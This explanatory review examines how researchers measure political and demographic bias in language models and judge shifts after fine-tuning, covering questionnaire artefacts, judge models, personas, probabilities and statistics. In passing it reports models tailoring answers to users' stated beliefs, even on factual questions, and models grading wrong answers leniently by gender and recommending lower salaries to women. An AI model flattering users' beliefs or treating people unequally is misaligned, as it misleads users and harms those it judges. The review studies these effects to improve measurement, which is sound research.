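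The Political Compass Test offers four answers to each statement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and its makers do not publish the scoring formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed the formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the test's website. They then tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, using 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format, option order and other features for each condition.

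The reconstruction shows that 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the score by an average of 1.11 points for an economic statement and 0.47 for a social one. If a model answered at random, its economic score would have a standard deviation of about two points (a variance of 3.91), so a two-point shift in a single completed questionnaire can be noise.

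The order of the options can distort the scores more. A model that always picks the first option ends up at 0 on the economic axis but 4.36 points from the centre on the social one. This is probably because agreement counts towards one end of the social axis more often than the other. By Debevc and colleagues' tally, agreement counts towards each end of the economic axis on nine statements, so a constant answer cancels out. On the social axis the split is 12 to 31, which leaves 19 statements uncancelled. Each is worth about half of 0.47, for a total of roughly 4.5 points. Debevc and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of social statements, but this imbalance seems to explain it better.

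To remove this artefact, Debevc and colleagues reversed the order of the options, the letters or numbers attached to them, or both, and averaged the results. A model that ignores the statements and follows only the format then scores zero on both axes. But a score near the centre may reflect either moderate answers or answers unrelated to the statements. Gemma-3-1B scored near the centre even though it chose a "strongly" option on almost 80% of the statements. Exactly half of its answers leaned libertarian-left, as expected by chance, compared with about 70% for Gemma-3-27B.

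Random answers are a serious problem for fine-tuning experiments because larger models usually start on the left, so any training that makes their answers more random will look like a move to the right. Checking how many answers lean each way, and how strongly, helps to tell a confused model from a moderate one. Training a second copy of the model to lean left also helps, because confusion would pull that copy towards the centre too.

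Translating the test often moved the scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points, but personas had far larger effects. Gemma-3-12B had an economic score of −2.73 without a persona, +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire and −7.42 as a Marxist. The personas usually kept their relative positions in all 14 languages. A large, deliberate change is therefore easy to detect, but a shift of half a point is no larger than the effect of translation.

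Such small differences can decide which of two models appears further left. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared five models in English, Spanish and French. Switching from English to another language reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs, though some of these models had very similar scores. The broad pattern held with new translations, but the size and sometimes the direction of particular shifts depended on the wording and the questionnaire. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out, however, that *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* found very few significant differences between languages when it used statements from voting-advice websites.

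Unusable answers may add to the differences between languages. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) gave the test in 14 languages, and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.5 unusable answers in English and 29.3 in Russian. The paper describes these figures as percentages in one place and as counts in another. The spread of the numbers fits counts better. If they are counts, almost half of the 62 answers in Russian were unusable.

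The test remains popular because it is easy to run. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it by arguing that open answers would be impractical for millions of responses, and that different questionnaires agree on the direction of models' political leanings. These are fair reasons to use the test to find which way a model leans, but they don't show that it measures the size of a shift reliably.

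### Forced answers, refusals and leading questions

A forced-choice test shows which option a model prefers when it has to pick one, but not whether it would take a side in an ordinary conversation. Wachter and colleagues found that partisan training nearly eliminated GPT-3.5's avoidance of political questions, and they argue that tests should measure avoidance and political leaning separately.

A model can seem to move left only because it avoids fewer questions. In an invented example, a base model avoids 90 of 100 questions and answers six from the left and four from the right. After neutral training in giving direct answers, it answers all 100, 60 from the left and 40 from the right. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), with avoidance counted as 0, its average falls from −0.02 to −0.20, although the share of its answers that come from the left is still 60%.

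Wachter and colleagues therefore fit two statistical models. The first estimates the probability that a language model avoids question $i$:

$$P(\text{avoid}_i) = \frac{e^{\alpha_i(\theta-\beta_i)}}{1+e^{\alpha_i(\theta-\beta_i)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general tendency to avoid questions, $\beta_i$ is the tendency at which a model avoids question $i$ half the time, and $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the question separates models that often avoid questions from those that rarely do. The second statistical model estimates political leaning from the remaining answers only. For the original GPT-3.5, these were about 800 of some 11,000 responses, and the questions that an often-avoiding model does answer may not be typical. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models are much less biased than earlier studies claimed. A safer conclusion is that these models rarely express a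 leaning unless pressed.

The question itself can also contain a hint. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) gave six models prompts in which a user stated a belief and then asked a yes-or-no question about it. The models tended to adapt their answers to the prompt, even on facts of mathematics and physics. To measure this, they reversed both the stated belief and the question, so that any model that ignores the user's belief, including one that always answers yes, agrees with it exactly half the time, whatever its own view of the topic. Similarly, asking a fine-tuned model both whether a tax cut is justified and whether it is unjustified would separate its politics from a general tendency to answer yes.

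### Open answers and their judges

Open-ended answers are closest to ordinary use, and they can show hedging, tone and arguments that a multiple-choice test would miss. The weak point of this method is its reliance on a judge model to score the answers.

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three judge models rated answers on a left-right political scale, and three people rated 100 of the same answers. The average ratings from the two groups correlated at 0.626, so the judges' scores account for about 39% of the variation in the human ratings. The researchers chose the condition in which the judges disagreed most, so agreement may be better in other conditions. Even a judge this imprecise can estimate the average leaning of many answers if its errors are random. But a new writing style could push all the errors in one direction, which is the worry with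 Chen and colleagues' models.

Claims that a judge agrees with people better than people agree with one another also need some care. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) reports such a result and explains that it likely arose because the researchers compared the judge with the average of three human ratings but compared individual people with each other. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual ratings. If half the variation in each person's ratings is noise, two people's ratings will correlate at 0.50, but one person's ratings will correlate at 0.61 with the average of three others. A judge that reaches 0.60 against the average would then seem better than a human rater, even though a human measured the same way would reach 0.61.

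Agreement between judges can't rule out a shared bias. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges with different political leanings, and their agreement was high (κ between 0.84 and 0.91). The judges also scored three control texts: one clearly left-leaning, one clearly right-leaning and one balanced. They separated the texts well, but they did not place the balanced one at the centre, and they penalised the right-leaning one strongly.

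Some of this error cancels out when measuring a bias shift. Suppose a judge gives a score of $a + bS$ to an answer whose true position is $S$. Subtracting the base model's score from the fine-tuned model's removes $a$, so a judge whose only error is placing every answer too far left by the same amount still measures the shift correctly. The factor $b$ remains, and if it is larger for right-leaning text than for left-leaning text, equal moves to the right and the left will appear unequal. This is one reason to be cautious about a small difference between the effects of left-wing and right-wing data.

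People and judges may also use different parts of the scale. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), human bias ratings followed the judge's overall trend but covered a narrower range. People gave higher scores than the judge to the answers it rated least biased and lower scores to those it rated most biased. Some narrowing is inevitable when two noisy sets of ratings do not match perfectly. Still, a large shift on a judge's scale may look smaller to a human reader.

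*Poli-Bias* (2026), which studies how models treat countries in international conflicts, combines several useful checks. Its judge came from a different company than the models it scored, and a second judge from another family rescored every pair of answers. Both judges also rescored some pairs with the countries' names hidden, and two people rated 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. Hiding the names had only a minor effect. For a politically fine-tuned model, the equivalent of hiding names would be to have another model rewrite all the answers in one plain style before the judge sees them.

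### Answering directly, in a role or as a prediction

A test prompt can ask a model for its own answer, ask it to answer as someone else, or ask it what that person would say. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026; a different team from the one that studied biographies) compared all three. Benevolence bias is a tendency to choose kinder, safer or more socially approved answers than people choose in the same surveys. The benchmark has 406 questions, and its scale sets the human answers at zero.

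For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini, the bias was largest when the model answered as itself, smaller when it played a role and smallest when it predicted someone else's choice. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that predicting another person's choice encourages a more detached answer. The bias stayed above the human baseline in all three cases. Translating the questions into Chinese also changed the size of the bias but did not reverse its direction.

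A bias shift after fine-tuning is a difference between two scores, so it is more fragile than the benevolence result might suggest. That result looks more reassuring than the Political Compass results, but the benevolence score measures the distance from a fixed human baseline, averaged over many questions. In the work of Levy Yeyati and colleagues, the signs that changed were those of differences between two scores of the same model. If two scores are close, a small error in either can reverse the sign of the difference.

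Researchers should at least use the same framing for the base model and the fine-tuned one. The comparison can still mislead, because fine-tuning can change how well a model plays a role. A fine-tuned model that does not adopt its assigned persona will differ from the base model in a role-play test, even if both give the same answers without a persona.

### Exams, grades and salaries

Whether a test finds bias can depend on the task. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on three kinds of task, using personas that differed in sex, ethnicity or migrant status. None of the models had been fine-tuned for the study.

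In the first task, the models took on personas and answered exam questions in 18 subjects. Five of the 720 comparisons between personas showed a significant difference. Up to 36 would be expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so these results give no sign that the personas affected how well the models answered.

In the second, the user had the persona and asked whether their answer to an exam question was correct. Some models accepted answers from women significantly more often than the same answers from men, and this happened with wrong answers too. No model accepted answers from men significantly more often.

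In the third, the user asked what salary to request for a job in Denver. Of 400 comparisons, 111 were significant, and the models often recommended substantially lower salaries to women than to men. Sorokovikova and colleagues also combined the characteristics with the highest average salaries into one profile and those with the lowest into another. The first, a male Asian expatriate, received significantly higher recommendations than the second, a female Hispanic refugee, in 35 of 40 cases.

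The exam alone would have made these models look fair. Averaging the grading and salary results into one gender score might have done the same, because the models graded women more leniently but were less generous to them on salary.

Sorokovikova and colleagues attribute the strong salary result to its economic setting, but the tasks differ in other ways. The persona belonged to the model in the exam and to the user in the other two tasks. An exam question has a correct answer, which leaves little room for a stereotype to affect the response, while a salary can vary by a few thousand dollars without being obviously wrong. They also collected 30 salary recommendations for each combination but only one answer to each exam question, so small differences were easier to detect in the salary task. One could test which of these differences matters by asking the model to guess the user's exam score,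 which would keep the academic subject but allow a graded judgement.

Simulated decisions such as salaries and hiring are still the most direct way to measure unequal treatment. After training on biographies, too, salaries changed much more than accuracy did. The main weakness of simulated decisions is that each result depends on the details of the scenario. Sixty answers to one hiring prompt measure the model's response to that prompt very precisely but provide little evidence about other employers, names or cities. A better test uses many scenarios and changes only the characteristic under study within each one.

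A model's political score also doesn't predict its decisions very well. Debevc and colleagues gave models personas that shifted their Political Compass scores by several points, but the choice of persona had a modest effect on hate-speech detection, typically changing the average probability of calling a text hateful by no more than 0.14.

### Reading probabilities instead of answers

Answer probabilities reveal a tendency early and also give steadier results than written answers. When Sorokovikova and colleagues scored Llama-3.1-8B by probability instead of written answers, the average standard deviation of its exam scores fell from 0.020 to 0.013.

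Scores for the listed options can mislead because the model may have been about to write something else. Debevc and colleagues rescaled the scores of the four answer keys to add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives the keys A to D probabilities of 0.6%, 0.2%, 0.1% and 0.1%. Rescaling turns these into 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, which looks like a clear opinion, although the model had a 99% chance of writing something else, such as a refusal. Without rescaling, a mere change of answer format can affect the scores, as probably happened with the Mistral models trained to judge factual claims. Reporting the total probability of all valid answers would reveal both problems.

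Probabilities also help to separate two kinds of uncertainty. If $C$ is the score and $s$ a particular version of the prompt, then

$$\text{Var}(C) = \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[\text{Var}(C \mid s)\bigr] + \text{Var}_s\bigl(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s]\bigr).$$

The first term is how much the model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same, and the second is how much its average score changes between prompts. Many researchers remove the first term by always taking the most likely answer. In the four largest models that Debevc and colleagues tested, this hardly reduced the total, because the scores became more sensitive to the prompt's wording. A test that gives the same result every time with one prompt may therefore give a quite different one when the prompt changes slightly.

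The probabilities a model assigns to a bare answer letter may also differ from the answer it gives after reasoning. When the models wrote an explanation before choosing an option, their scores tended to be further left. With Qwen's reasoning mode, the economic score differed by 1.91 points, though this comparison used only 12 matching prompts per model.

### What a shift of 0.10 can prove

Suppose a team trains a model on right-leaning answers about housing and tests it on other subjects, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The model moves right by 0.10. A control, trained on the same questions with balanced answers of similar length and style, moves right by 0.06. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The effect of the slant is

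$$(S_{\text{slanted}} - S_{\text{base}}) - (S_{\text{control}} - S_{\text{base}}) = S_{\text{slanted}} - S_{\text{control}} = 0.04.$$

The result does not depend on the base model, but the team still needs the base model to see that more than half of the apparent shift came from something both datasets shared. That might be the topic, the academic tone or a greater willingness to answer, and the team cannot use the control to distinguish between these.

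Whether the remaining 0.04 is real depends on how much training runs differ. Suppose the team trains three slanted copies, which move by 0.07, 0.10 and 0.13, and three controls, which move by 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is then about −0.03 to 0.11, so the slant may have had no effect. With ten copies of each and the same spread, the interval would be 0.01 to 0.07, and the team could reasonably say that the slant moved the model a little to the right. Collecting 10,000 more answers from one copy would not help, because it would only measure that copy more precisely. The tiny p-values reported by Kamal and colleagues have the same limitation.

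A left-leaning dataset would strengthen the case. If copies trained on it moved right by 0.02 on average, they would be 0.04 to the left of the control, just as the right-leaning copies are 0.04 to its right.

The team should also check that fine-tuning has not damaged the models' general abilities. Graham and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models scored within one percentage point of GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so general damage is less likely to explain the models' political shifts.

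A convincing measurement needs at least a comparison with the base model and a control fine-tune, several training runs on each dataset, test prompts that vary in wording and option order, and two tests with different sources of error. Two political questionnaires are a poor pair because refusals and option order can distort both. Combining open-ended questions with forced choices is better because a change in writing style mainly distorts the open answers, while a preference for the first option distorts only the forced choices.
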